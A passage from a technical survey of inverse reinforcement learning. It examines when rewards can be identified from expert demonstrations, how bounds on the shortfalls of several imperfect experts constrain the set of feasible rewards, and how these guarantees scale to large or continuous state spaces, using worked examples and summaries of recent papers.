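Choices alone also determine the reward only up to division by the noise scale $\lambda$. Not knowing $\lambda$ doesn't affect which policies are better, but it does affect predictions about a bonus in known units. If $\lambda$ were 1 instead of 0.25, the same choices in the original environment would imply that a bonus of 0.4 raises the probability of $b$ from 21% to only 28%, instead of 57%.

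### What recent offline work assumes

Kang and colleagues try to recover the reward only in states that the expert reaches. They assume that the expert follows the softmax model with a known noise scale, and that the reward of one anchor action is known in every state. Omitting the unreached states doesn't matter in the original environment, because no policy can reach a state that a softmax expert never reaches. It can matter if a change to the environment makes new states reachable.

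Van der Laan and colleagues allow more general anchors, such as fixing the average reward over several actions. They assume that no action's probability gets arbitrarily close to zero and that the data cover every state they lead to. Their error bound includes a coverage coefficient that compares the data with the anchor policy, which always takes the anchor action, rather than with the expert's policy or the best policy. This is because the backward calculation follows the anchor from state to state, so the observer needs to know where repeatedly taking the anchor action leads.

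An anchor action that the expert rarely takes can therefore lead to large estimation errors. When van der Laan and colleagues increased the number of actions in a simulation from 5 to 40, the number of recorded anchor actions fell from about 6,400 to 800. The mean squared error of an older method that learns only from those recordings rose above 4, while that of their own method, which also uses the other actions, stayed below 0.5.

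In the two-step example, the well-covered anchor is $a$, but assuming it always has zero reward gives the wrong answer when the corridors are swapped. Using $b$ as the anchor gives the right answer, but the expert picks $b$ only 2% of the time in $L$.

Van der Laan and colleagues' bound also depends on $\underline p$, the smallest probability of any action. One term grows like $1/\sqrt{\underline p\,n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions. Keeping that term constant takes about 440 times as much data if the rarest action appears once in 22,000 visits instead of once in 50. They suggest a minimum for estimated probabilities to keep the calculation stable, but a minimum of one in 1,000 would make a gap of 10 noise units look like 6.9.

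An observer may be able to measure the missing quantity instead of assuming it. Van der Laan and colleagues use a second dataset that records states and outcomes, but not actions, for people who behave like the expert. The average outcome in each state replaces the anchor. In a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 such records, this roughly halved the error, from 0.44 with an anchor to 0.21. In the two-step example, such records would show that people in $L$ receive about 0.98 on average and people in $R$ receive nothing, which rules out E.

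### If the choice model is wrong

The softmax model adds to the inference only by assuming that people's mistakes become less frequent at a particular rate as they get worse. Data from one environment can't test this assumption because, as van der Laan and colleagues note, any choice frequencies can be explained by some reward under the model, as long as every action appears.

Suppose the expert instead picks the best action 98% of the time, however much reward is at stake. The true reward is 10 for $a$ in $L$, 1 for $a$ in $R$ and 0 otherwise. The expert plays $a$ 98% of the time in all three states. An observer who uses the softmax model with $\lambda=0.25$ and correctly assumes that $b$ always has reward 0 infers a reward of 0.97 for $a$ in all three states, even with unlimited data. If the corridors are swapped, an agent trained on this inferred reward plays $a$ and gets 1 instead of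 10.

Changing how far ahead we assume the expert looks can also reverse which action appears to have the higher reward. Magnac and Thesmar note that a model in which people care only about the present can explain any data that a forward-looking model can. Applied to the expert with reward B, the present-only model implies that the reward for $a$ in $s_0$ is 0.33 higher than the reward for $b$, when it is actually 0.5 lower. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume that the expert cares only about the present.

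The gap inferred from rare choices is especially sensitive to the assumed distribution of shocks. Under the softmax model, the gap for an action chosen once in 22,000 visits is 2.6 times the gap for one chosen once in 50. With normally distributed shocks, it is only 1.9 times as large. Few datasets contain enough rare choices to distinguish the two distributions, and by Magnac and Thesmar's result, choices from one environment couldn't do so anyway without further assumptions about payoffs.

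Pooling different people causes another kind of error. If half of them strongly prefer $a$ and half $b$, the combined data show an even split, which means indifference under the softmax model. Magnac and Thesmar's main result assumes there are no lasting differences between people that the analyst can't see. When they allow such differences, even more remains undetermined, and recovering the payoffs requires additional assumptions.

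More environments can expose some of these errors. When the corridors are swapped, the expert who slips 2% of the time plays $b$ 98% of the time. Under the softmax model, this and the original data imply that $L$ is worth 0.97 more than $R$, but the anchored rewards make the two states equally valuable. The observer can't tell whether the anchor or the choice model is wrong. Without the anchor, the softmax model fits both environments, even though the real difference between $L$ and $R$ is about 9.

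Now suppose that, in a third environment, $a$ leads to $L$ half the time and to $R$ otherwise, while $b$ always leads to $R$. The softmax model predicts that the expert will play $a$ 87.5% of the time. If the expert still plays it 98% of the time, no reward can explain the choices in all three environments under that model.

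## Can several imperfect experts make up for missing coverage?

An observer who doesn't trust the softmax model can make the weaker assumption that the expert's return, mistakes included, is at most a stated amount below the best possible return. The difference between the two returns is the expert's shortfall. The observer then doesn't have to explain why the expert sometimes plays $b$ in $s_0$, as long as doing so lowers the return only slightly.

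A bound on an expert's shortfall is a linear condition on the reward, so an observer with several experts can impose one condition per expert and keep the rewards that satisfy them all.

### Optimal behaviour as a linear program

The linear form comes from describing a policy by its visits. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, work with processes that run forever with a discount factor $\gamma$. The occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ of a policy is the share of its discounted time that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A set of non-negative numbers $d(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the flow into each state equals the flow out of it:

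$$\sum_a d(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

where $\mu_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The policy's return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)d(s,a)$. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

Every linear program has a partner with the same optimal value. Here the partner chooses one number $v(s)$ per state:

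$$\min_v\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

Any $v$ that satisfies the constraints gives an upper bound on the return of every policy, and the lowest such bound is the best possible return. So the expert is optimal exactly when some $v$ gives a bound equal to the expert's return. In the two-step example, without discounting, the lowest possible $v(s_0)$ is the larger of $r_1(s_0,a)+v(L)$ and $r_1(s_0,b)+v(R)$, where $v(L)$ and $v(R)$ are the best rewards in those states. Setting this value equal to the expert's return gives the two inequalities from the weaker definition of fit.

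Using only the expert's recordings, Kim and colleagues estimate the occupancy measure and the transitions, loosen the constraints to allow for errors, and keep every reward that brings the bound to within $\epsilon_g$ of the expert's return. They chose this approach partly because the penalties in RLP produce a nonconvex set of rewards that is hard to search. Their own set is polyhedral, so another linear program can pick a reward from it.

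Their Theorem 3.3 covers $N$ recordings of $H$ steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, under every reward in the set, the expert's return is at most

$$\epsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+(1-\gamma^H)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\log\tfrac1\delta}+B\sqrt{\tfrac{2SA}{N}\log\tfrac2\delta}\right)$$

below that of any policy that visits no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the expert does. $B$ does the job of a concentrability coefficient. The term with $\gamma^H$ is there because the recordings stop after $H$ steps and the process doesn't. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 20 steps, the lengths in their experiments, this term is at least 0.72 however many recordings there are, and returns only range from −1 to 1. For 10 states, 2 actions and an expert who visits all 20 pairs equally often, covering every policy takes $B=20$. It then takes 118 steps to bring the $\gamma^H$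 term below 0.05, and about 7.7 million recordings to bring the last term down to 0.1 at 95% confidence.

Kim and colleagues write that a large enough $B$ covers every policy, but this is true only if the expert visits every pair that some policy can reach. Their derivation describes a policy by the ratio of its visits to the expert's and sets the ratio to zero where the expert never goes, which drops visits to those pairs from the calculation. The program also fixes the reward of such pairs at zero, which reduces their constraint to $0\ge0$. In the two-step example, if the reward is −1 for each of the expert's two actions and 0 for everything else, the expert gets −2 and an agent that plays $b$ twice gets 0. With recordings of the expert alone, the program accepts this reward because the data contain nothing to compare the expert with.

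To avoid picking the zero reward or a similar one, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the gap in return between the expert and a random policy, which requires a few recordings of the random policy. In the two-step example, this gives 1 for each of the expert's actions and 0 elsewhere, so the agent only learns to imitate the expert. They can also add people's comparisons between pairs of recordings, each as a linear constraint. In small random processes, the policies that were optimal under their rewards came closer to the true optimum than those from a maximum-likelihood method, and the comparisons improved the results further.

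### An optimal expert and some weaker ones

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study a setting with one optimal expert and several imperfect ones. Their motivating example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and trainees on the same track. For each imperfect expert, the observer knows a bound $\xi$ on how far the expert's value falls below the optimal expert's in any state.

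Poiani and colleagues prove that an imperfect expert constrains only one part of the reward mapping, the losses for actions that the optimal expert does not take. From any starting state, the imperfect expert's expected discounted sum of these losses must be at most $\xi$.

Suppose an imperfect expert in the two-step example plays $b$ in $s_0$ half the time and otherwise plays $a$, with a shortfall of at most 0.3. Playing $b$ can then lose at most $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. This excludes "prize in $L$", under which $b$ loses 1, but not reward B, under which it loses 0.5. If the expert played $b$ only one time in ten, the same shortfall would allow a loss of $0.3/0.1 = 3$, which is more than any reward between 0 and 1 can produce in two steps. An imperfect expert is therefore most informative when they often act differently from the optimal expert and still do nearly as well.

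Imperfect experts leave the value function completely unconstrained. Rewards B and E from the previous section differ by a potential and have the same losses, so no number of imperfect experts in the same environment can distinguish them.

Whether a reward satisfies the bound on losses also depends on its scale. A reward of 0.6 for $a$ in $L$ is "prize in $L$" in smaller units, and it satisfies the bound. In general, any reward that fits the optimal expert satisfies the bound if we shrink it enough, so a known shortfall narrows down what the optimal expert wants only if the observer also knows the units.

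Poiani and colleagues analyse a learner with a simulator that answers each query with a next state and one action from every expert. They prove that estimating the smaller set is at least as hard as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone. It can be harder, because the learner must also estimate how often the imperfect experts take their rarer actions. Querying every state-action pair equally often achieves the best possible rate when each $\xi$ is no larger than the smallest probability with which an imperfect expert takes an action.

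### Dropping the optimal expert

In 2026, Kim and colleagues removed the optimal expert altogether. They have $K$ imperfect experts with occupancy measures $d^1,\dots,d^K$, and someone declares an upper bound $\epsilon^k$ on each expert's shortfall. Because their rewards sum to one, the declared numbers refer to a fixed scale. The joint feasible set contains every such reward for which some $v$ satisfies the constraints of the linear program above and

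$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d^k(s,a)\ \le\ \epsilon^k\quad\text{for every expert } k.$$

The same $v$ applies to every expert, because the best possible return depends on the reward, not on who is acting. Each expert adds one inequality, so adding experts can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it.

The constraints on $v$ apply to every action, including those that no expert tried, and the theory assumes the transition probabilities are known. An observer who has only recordings can learn more by pooling them across experts. An expert who wrongly plays $b$ in $s_0$ shows where that action leads, which settles rewards B and D without any declared shortfall. The earlier problem remains for actions that nobody tried. Kim and colleagues' version of the method for recordings checks the constraints only on the state-action pairs in the data.

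Suppose the true reward in the two-step example gives 0.1 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$ in $s_0$, 0.4 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$ in $L$, and 0.1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ in $R$. Playing $a$ twice earns 0.5. One expert plays $b$ and then $a$, another plays $a$ and then $b$, and both earn 0.3, so we declare a shortfall of 0.2 for each. The two constraints exclude a reward of 1 for $b$ in $R$ and 0 elsewhere, because playing $b$ twice would earn 1 and both experts would earn nothing. But a reward of 0.6 for $b$ in $s_0$ and 0.4 for $b$ in $L$ passes, because it rewards the mistake each expert makes by playing $b$. The experts earn 0.6 and 0.4 under it, the best possible return is 0.6, and playing $a$ twice earns nothing.

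### When does another expert help?

Theorem 3.5 gives a condition under which a new expert is sure to shrink the set. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the new expert's visits that go to pairs no earlier expert visited, and let $Z$ be the number of pairs that earlier experts visited. The set shrinks if the new expert's declared shortfall is less than $\alpha/Z$. For example, if earlier experts visited 30 pairs and 0.3 of the new expert's visits go to other pairs, the theorem guarantees a smaller set when the declared shortfall is below $0.3/30=0.01$.

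The proof uses one reward, which gives $1/30$ to each known pair and zero to the rest. All the earlier experts earn $1/30$ under it, and nobody can earn more, so this reward is in the current set. The new expert earns 70% of that, a shortfall of 0.01. If the declared shortfall is smaller than 0.01, the new expert's data excludes this reward from the set.

A limit of 0.01 is 30% of the best return under that particular reward, but it would be 2% under a true reward concentrated on a few pairs, where the best return might be 0.5. The test is sufficient but not necessary. The exact condition is that some reward still in the set gives the new expert a shortfall larger than the declared one.

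The other two theorems are about how large the final set's error can be. Kim and colleagues measure this error by the gap, the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any reward in the set. They assume throughout that the declared shortfalls are true for every reward they hope to recover.

By Theorem 3.6, the gap is at most

$$\min\ \big\{\,\|d-d^\star\|_1+\epsilon\,\big\},$$

where $d^\star$ is the optimal occupancy measure and the minimum is over all weighted averages of the experts, with $\epsilon$ the average of their declared shortfalls. An average of experts has a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ under every reward in the set. Since no reward entry is above 1, moving from $d$ to $d^\star$ changes the return by at most the total difference in visits. If one expert departs from the optimal visits 5% of the time and has a declared shortfall of 0.02, the gap is at most $0.10+0.02=0.12$.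 This helps only if somebody already behaves almost optimally.

Theorem 3.7 is for experts whose behaviour isn't close to optimal. Take a bad reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than $\delta$. Suppose there is a reward $r'$ that does make the optimal policy optimal, and an expert $k$ whose shortfall under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of the declared limit. Suppose also that the optimal policy's lead over this expert is larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. Then the expert's shortfall under $\tilde r$ is

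$$\underbrace{\text{shortfall of the optimal policy}}_{>\,\delta}+\underbrace{\text{its lead over expert }k}_{>\,\epsilon^k-\delta}\ >\ \epsilon^k,$$

so the expert's constraint excludes $\tilde r$. If the experts between them exclude every bad reward this way, the gap is at most $\delta$. The experts may each be wrong about most things, provided that the declared limits leave little slack and each bad reward makes somebody look worse than declared.

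This condition fails for any reward that is positive on only one state-action pair, if the optimal policy never visits that pair. The optimal policy earns nothing under such a reward, so it can't have a lead over any other policy. The theorem as stated therefore can't give a $\delta$ smaller than the largest share of time that some policy can spend on such a pair. The proof still works if the lead may equal the required bound instead of exceeding it, but then only an expert with a declared shortfall of at most $\delta$ can exclude this reward.

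### Weak versions of every reward

A simpler argument shows why small declared shortfalls are necessary. Suppose the smallest one is 0.1. Any reward, however wrong, can be mixed with a constant reward, one part to nine. Every policy earns the same from the constant part, so the mixture has the same optimal policies as the original reward, and every shortfall is a tenth of what it was. Returns on this scale are at most 1, so no expert's shortfall exceeds 0.1 and the mixture satisfies every constraint.

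So if every declared shortfall is positive, the joint set excludes no behaviour at all. For any policy that some reward makes optimal, the set contains a weak version of that reward. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the gap is in absolute units and the optimal policy loses at most 0.1 under the mixture. But an agent trained on the mixture would follow a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. Removing the gap requires an expert with a declared shortfall of zero, and if that declaration is true, the expert is optimal.

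An observer needs some lower limit as well, so that the reward can't fade into a constant. Kim and colleagues offer three ways to get one:

- **Comparisons between experts.** If someone knows that one expert outperforms another by at least 0.05, a linear constraint can require that lead, and weak versions of a reward fail it. Leads add up along a chain, so 0.05 and then 0.03 guarantee a difference of at least 0.08 between the best and worst policies.
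- **A margin against untried actions.** The observer can require every pair that no expert visited to be worse than optimal by a fixed amount. This rules out by assumption the possibility that all the experts overlooked something good.
- **A poor baseline.** Among the rewards in the set, the observer picks the one that gives the experts the largest average lead over a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random.

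The baseline rule favours strong rewards over weak ones, but it can't replace missing evidence. With the two experts who each play $b$ once, and random play as the baseline, it puts all the reward on $b$ in $L$ and $a$ in $R$. It assigns no reward to $a$ in $L$, which neither expert played, even though that action is worth the most under the true reward.

### Twenty portals and five tools

Kim and colleagues tested the baseline rule in a 20-by-20 grid, with a goal in one corner and random starting cells. Twenty portals carry an agent from one cell to another if it chooses to enter. Each expert knows some of the portals and otherwise takes the best route that ignores them. In one design, the first expert knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the last, who knows all twenty. In the other, each expert knows a single portal, so later experts are no better than earlier ones, but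 adding them still increases the group's coverage. Each expert supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps, and the results are averages over 20 random maps.

The comparison method was maximum entropy, which fits the softmax model to the pooled recordings. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Design | Experts | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
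|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert knows more than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each expert knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The lower half is more interesting because none of its experts is nearly optimal. Maximum entropy barely improves, since 19 of the 20 experts ignore any given portal and the method tends to assign high reward to what experts do often. For example, suppose one expert picks the better of two actions 90% of the time and five others always pick the worse one. With a noise scale of 1, the softmax fit puts all the reward on the worse action. If the declared shortfalls are 0.1 for the good expert and 1 for the others, the worse action's reward in the joint set can exceed the better action's by at most 0.11. This limit comes from the good expert alone, because a shortfall of 1 constrains nothing.

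The grid experiment declared a shortfall of 0.1 for every expert, even the one who knows every portal and has no shortfall. At 0.1, Theorem 3.5 guarantees a smaller set only when fewer than 10 pairs are known, and with random starting cells a single expert already visits about 400. The joint set at this level also contains a weak version of every reward, so much of the result must come from the baseline rule. A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on the measure used. The baseline rule makes such a reward unlikely, but the table doesn't show how well an agent trained on the learned reward would do under the true one. A noise scale of 1 probably also handicaps maximum entropy, since it implies near-random choices unless the reward is concentrated on a few pairs.

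The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five artificial experts could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 tasks to score answers, using penalties instead of exact constraints. On 200 new tasks, they then measured how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

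Their method won 63.7% of these comparisons with one expert and 75.2% with all five. It averaged 70.2%, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. The improvement with more experts fits the idea that coverage can replace quality. But their method also received a baseline answer in which every tool name was the placeholder, which identifies the experts' mistakes. Maximum entropy did not receive this baseline, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the constraints.

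### Who supplies the bounds?

Someone has to specify how far each expert falls short of optimal, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation. A racing team can judge this from lap times, but in that case it already knows much of the reward. When the reward is unknown, any stated shortfall is a claim about the same reward the observer is trying to infer, in units that depend on how that reward is spread over all the state-action pairs.

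When the shortfalls are unknown, they advise starting with generous values and lowering them gradually while watching the size of the constraint violations and performance on a validation task. A validation task is easy to build for the arithmetic test because the right answers are known, but an observer who wants to learn what somebody values has no known answers to check against. The observer also can't detect a false declaration from contradictions among the shortfall constraints, because the constant reward satisfies all of them whatever the data. Required leads between experts can conflict with the shortfall constraints, however, which gives the observer at least some warning.

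Overstating the expert's shortfall only makes the set larger, but understating it can exclude the true reward. The expert from the previous section slips 2% of the time, whatever the stakes. The true reward is 10 for $a$ in $L$ and 1 for $a$ in $R$, or 0.91 and 0.09 when scaled to sum to one, and the expert's shortfall under it is about 0.034. The softmax model wrongly inferred that $a$ is worth the same in both states. With a declared shortfall of 0.035, the set contains both the true reward and one that gives 0.5 to $a$ in each state, so the constraint avoids the softmax model's error but doesn't identify which reward is correct. With a declared shortfall of 0.03, the set excludes the true reward but keeps the wrong one, because the expert's shortfall under the wrong one is only 0.01.

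## Do the guarantees hold in large or continuous state spaces?

Most of the sample bounds so far grow with the number of states, and many practical problems have too many states to count. Suppose a driving record describes each moment with ten readings, such as speed and distance to the next car, each rounded to one of ten levels. With these $10^{10}$ states, the main term of RLP's bound for the expert's path rises to $10^{23}$ recordings, from 6.4 million for 80 states and 10 steps.

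Rounding the readings more finely makes repeat visits to the same state rarer. If the readings are continuous, the same state practically never occurs twice, so every visit count is 0 or 1 and a method that treats each state separately has nothing to average. Concentrability coefficients also grow quickly with the number of readings. If a policy reaches some value of each of 50 independent readings 1.5 times as often as the data do, it reaches the combination $1.5^{50}$ times as often, or about 640 million.

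An observer can learn in a large or continuous state space only by assuming that data about one state carry over to others. The usual method is function approximation, which replaces a table of values with a formula that has fewer parameters.

### Why linear structure doesn't save the feasible set

The simplest version of this assumption is the linear decision process. Each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and both the transitions and the reward are linear in them:

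$$p_h(s'|s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle.$$

The observer knows $\phi$ but not $\mu_h$ or $\theta_h$. A reward now consists of $d$ numbers per step, however many states there are.

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove that any algorithm that reliably estimates the feasible set needs a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, even if the expert never randomises and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state.

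Even when the reward is linear in a single feature, a learner may have to check nearly every state to find the feasible set, because the expert's choice in one state can change it. In an example of our own, a one-step process has 1,000 equally likely starting states, and the feature is 1 for action $a$ and −1 for action $b$ in every state. The reward is then determined by one number, $\theta$. If the expert always plays $a$, every $\theta\ge0$ is feasible. If the expert plays $b$ in one state and $a$ in the rest, only $\theta=0$ makes both choices optimal, so the feasible set shrinks to the zero reward.

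Lazzati and colleagues give a general condition for this collapse: no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions the expert declined. As stated, the condition is too broad, because it pools features from all states, while the expert's action only has to beat the alternatives in the same state. Suppose the feature value is 0.5 for the expert's action and 0 for the alternative in one state, and 1 and 0.75 in another. No threshold separates the expert's two values from the alternatives' two values, but a reward equal to the feature explains both choices.

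The difficulty comes entirely from having to learn the expert's policy. If the observer already knows that policy, about $H^5d(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes of exploration are enough to estimate the feasible set, regardless of the number of states. In small processes, exploration was the harder part.

### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

The feasible set excludes the reward $\theta=1$ for the expert who plays $b$ in one state out of 1,000, although the expert's return under it is 0.998 and the best possible return is 1. Lazzati and colleagues therefore use the kind of score mentioned earlier, which they call (non)compatibility:

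$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J(\pi^E;r).$$

This is the expert's shortfall under $r$. It is zero for feasible rewards, 0.002 for $\theta=1$ in the example, and 1.998 for $\theta=-1$, under which nearly all of the expert's choices are wrong. One unusual choice in one state barely changes the shortfall, so the learner no longer needs to find it.

CATY-IRL scores a candidate reward by the gap between the best possible return and the expert's return. With linear rewards, the expert's return depends only on the average feature values at each step of the expert's recordings. These are $Hd$ numbers in total, and the algorithm can estimate them from about $H^3d\log\frac1\delta/\epsilon^2$ recordings. To estimate the best possible return, it explores the environment for about $H^5d(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes. It explores only once, without knowing which rewards it will have to judge,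 and then estimates the score of any candidate reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated score is within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

For 10 steps, 20 features and an error of 1, the main terms are 20,000 recordings and 40 million episodes, whether the process has 80 states or $10^{10}$. Without linear structure, using the score doesn't remove the dependence on the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm then needs on the order of $H^3SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes to grade every reward.

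The observer accepts rewards whose score is below a threshold. Because the scores are accurate to within $\epsilon$, lowering the threshold by $\epsilon$ gives a subset of the rewards with a small shortfall, and raising it by $\epsilon$ gives a superset. These sets bracket a looser target than the feasible set that PIRLO brackets.

The score has the same ambiguity as the feasible set. In one of their examples, an expert who likes muffins slightly more than cake, and hates vegetable soup, always eats the muffin. A reward that ranks cake just above the muffin and soup far below has a score of 0.01, and so does one that ranks soup just above the muffin and cake far below. As with declared shortfalls, any positive threshold also admits a scaled-down version of every reward.

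### What is lost without exploration

Calculating the best possible return requires data on actions the expert didn't take. A learner that explores can collect this data, but recordings may not contain it. Suppose again that nobody has tried $b$ in $s_0$ in the two-step example. The score of reward B could then be anything from 0 (if $b$ leads to $R$) to 0.5 (if $b$ leads to $L$), and more recordings of the same kind won't narrow the range.

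*Reward Compatibility* uses the best and worst scores over the environments that agree with the covered data, much as the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets do for membership. For finite processes, its offline algorithm needs a number of recordings of order

$$\frac{H^4\log\frac1\delta}{\epsilon^2\rho_{\min}}\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest positive visitation probability in the data. This bound is useless in a continuous space, and the paper gives no offline result for linear processes. The reason is that its best and worst scores depend on which individual state-action pairs the data cover. In a linear process, a pair that nobody has visited can still be well covered if its features resemble those of visited pairs, so the scores need a new definition. No later work seems to have supplied one.

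### Coverage relative to a model class

A notion of coverage that suits large spaces does exist for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Uehara and Sun assume that the true transition model $P^\star$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal M$ of candidate models. For a policy $\pi$, they define

$$C^\dagger_\pi=\sup_{P'\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P^\star)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P^\star)^2\big]}.$$

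Here TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two next-state distributions. The numerator averages it over the pairs that $\pi$ visits and the denominator over the pairs in the data. The coefficient is large if some candidate model is accurate on the pairs in the data but wrong on the pairs that $\pi$ visits. It is never larger than the largest ratio, over all pairs, of a pair's frequency under $\pi$ to its frequency in the data.

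Suppose the observer of the two-step example knows from a floor plan that the two corridors lead to different rooms, but not which leads where. The class then contains two models, and one recording of $a$ leading to $L$ is enough to show where both corridors lead. For the policy that plays $b$ and then $a$, the tabular coefficient is infinite because nobody has tried $b$. The model-based coefficient is 1 because the wrong model is as wrong about $a$ as it is about $b$. If the class also contains a model in which both corridors lead to $L$, the coefficient becomes infinite again. If that model is the true one but the class omits it, the observer confidently but wrongly concludes that $b$ leads to $R$.

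Uehara and Sun's method picks the policy with the best worst-case return over all the candidate models that fit the data well. Compared with any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it loses at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger_\pi\,\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions. The number of states doesn't appear, and a similar bound holds for infinite classes.

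Coefficients can be more specific when the process has more structure. In linear processes, the data only need to cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses. If each of the 50 readings evolves separately, the coefficient can depend on the worst ratio for a single reading, which reduces it from 640 million to about 1.5. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) lists several other coverage measures that take the function class into account.

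Poor coverage is still harmful. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a linear process that has only five features but requires an enormous dataset because its concentrability coefficient is 10,000. It concludes that coverage usually matters more than model complexity.

Uehara and Sun also assume a known reward and compare their learned policy with one other policy at a time. But certifying that a reward is feasible requires evidence about the alternatives to the expert's path.

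### CLARE: lowering rewards in the learned model

Two methods from 2023 work with continuous states and learn a model of the environment from recorded data. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the first, *CLARE* (conservative model-based reward learning), to stop a learned reward from misleading an agent outside the data. It uses a small expert dataset and a larger, lower-quality one.

CLARE alternates between updating a reward and improving a policy inside the learned model. The reward update lowers the loss

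$$L(r|\pi)=Z_\beta\,\mathbb E_{\hat\rho^\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\tilde\rho^E}[r]-\mathbb E_{\tilde\rho^D}[\beta r]+Z_\beta\,\psi(r).$$

$\hat\rho^\pi$ is the current policy's visitation distribution in the learned model, $\tilde\rho^E$ is the frequency of each state-action pair in the expert's data, and $\tilde\rho^D$ is its frequency in all the data. $\beta$ is a weight for each recorded pair, $Z_\beta$ is one plus the average weight, and $\psi$ keeps the rewards small. The update lowers the reward wherever the current policy goes in the learned model, and raises it on the expert's data and on other data with positive weight. With all the weights at zero, this is ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a learned model.

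Yue and colleagues choose the weights using a bound on how far a policy falls short of the expert. If rewards are between −1 and 1 and returns are discounted averages, then

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\hat\rho^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(T,\hat T)\big]+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\rho^\pi,\tilde\rho^E)+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde\rho^E,\rho^E).$$

$T$ and $\hat T$ are the true and learned transitions. The first term is the model's error along the policy's path, the second is the distance from the recorded expert behaviour, and the third comes from having few expert recordings.

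Moving a small share $m$ of the visits from an expert pair to the best-modelled pair adds $2m$ to the second term of the bound. It reduces the first term by $m$ times the difference in model error between the two pairs, multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The policy that minimises the bound therefore copies the expert except where the difference in model error, multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, exceeds 2. With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 198, so the policy departs from the expert wherever the model error is more than about one percentage point above the minimum. An average error of 1% along the path already makes the first term 1.98, when two returns can differ by at most 2.

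The theorem that turns this rule into weights assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the model's error is known for every state-action pair, and that any pair missing from the data has a larger error than the best-modelled pair. The data need not cover the expert's path, because the bound just gets worse where the model is poor. The bound concerns only the policy's return, so it doesn't imply that the learned reward is close to the expert's, or even feasible in the real environment.

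Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots, using 10,000 state-action pairs per task. CLARE had the highest return among the methods they compared in 11 of 12 settings. On the two-legged Walker2d with half expert and half random data, its return was 2,874, compared with 18 for behavioural cloning. With expert data alone, CLARE nearly matched the expert on Walker2d but reached less than half the expert's return on Half-Cheetah.

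### Maximum likelihood with a learned world model

The second method, Offline ML-IRL, puts its conservatism in the planning step. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, look for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the expert's recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

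For each $\theta$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximises the discounted sum of $r_\theta+U$ plus an entropy bonus in the learned model $\hat P$. The penalty $U$ lowers the value of state-action pairs where the model is uncertain. This definition in effect assumes that the expert follows the softmax model with a noise scale of 1 and avoids pairs that the dataset covers poorly.

The likelihood is hard to optimise directly, so the algorithm uses a substitute objective. Its error is at most a constant times the model's average error on the expert's path. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transition data need to cover only the pairs the expert visits. Writing $\Omega$ for these pairs and $S^E$ for the number of states among them, they prove that about

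$$\frac{\gamma^2\,|\Omega|\,S^E}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta}$$

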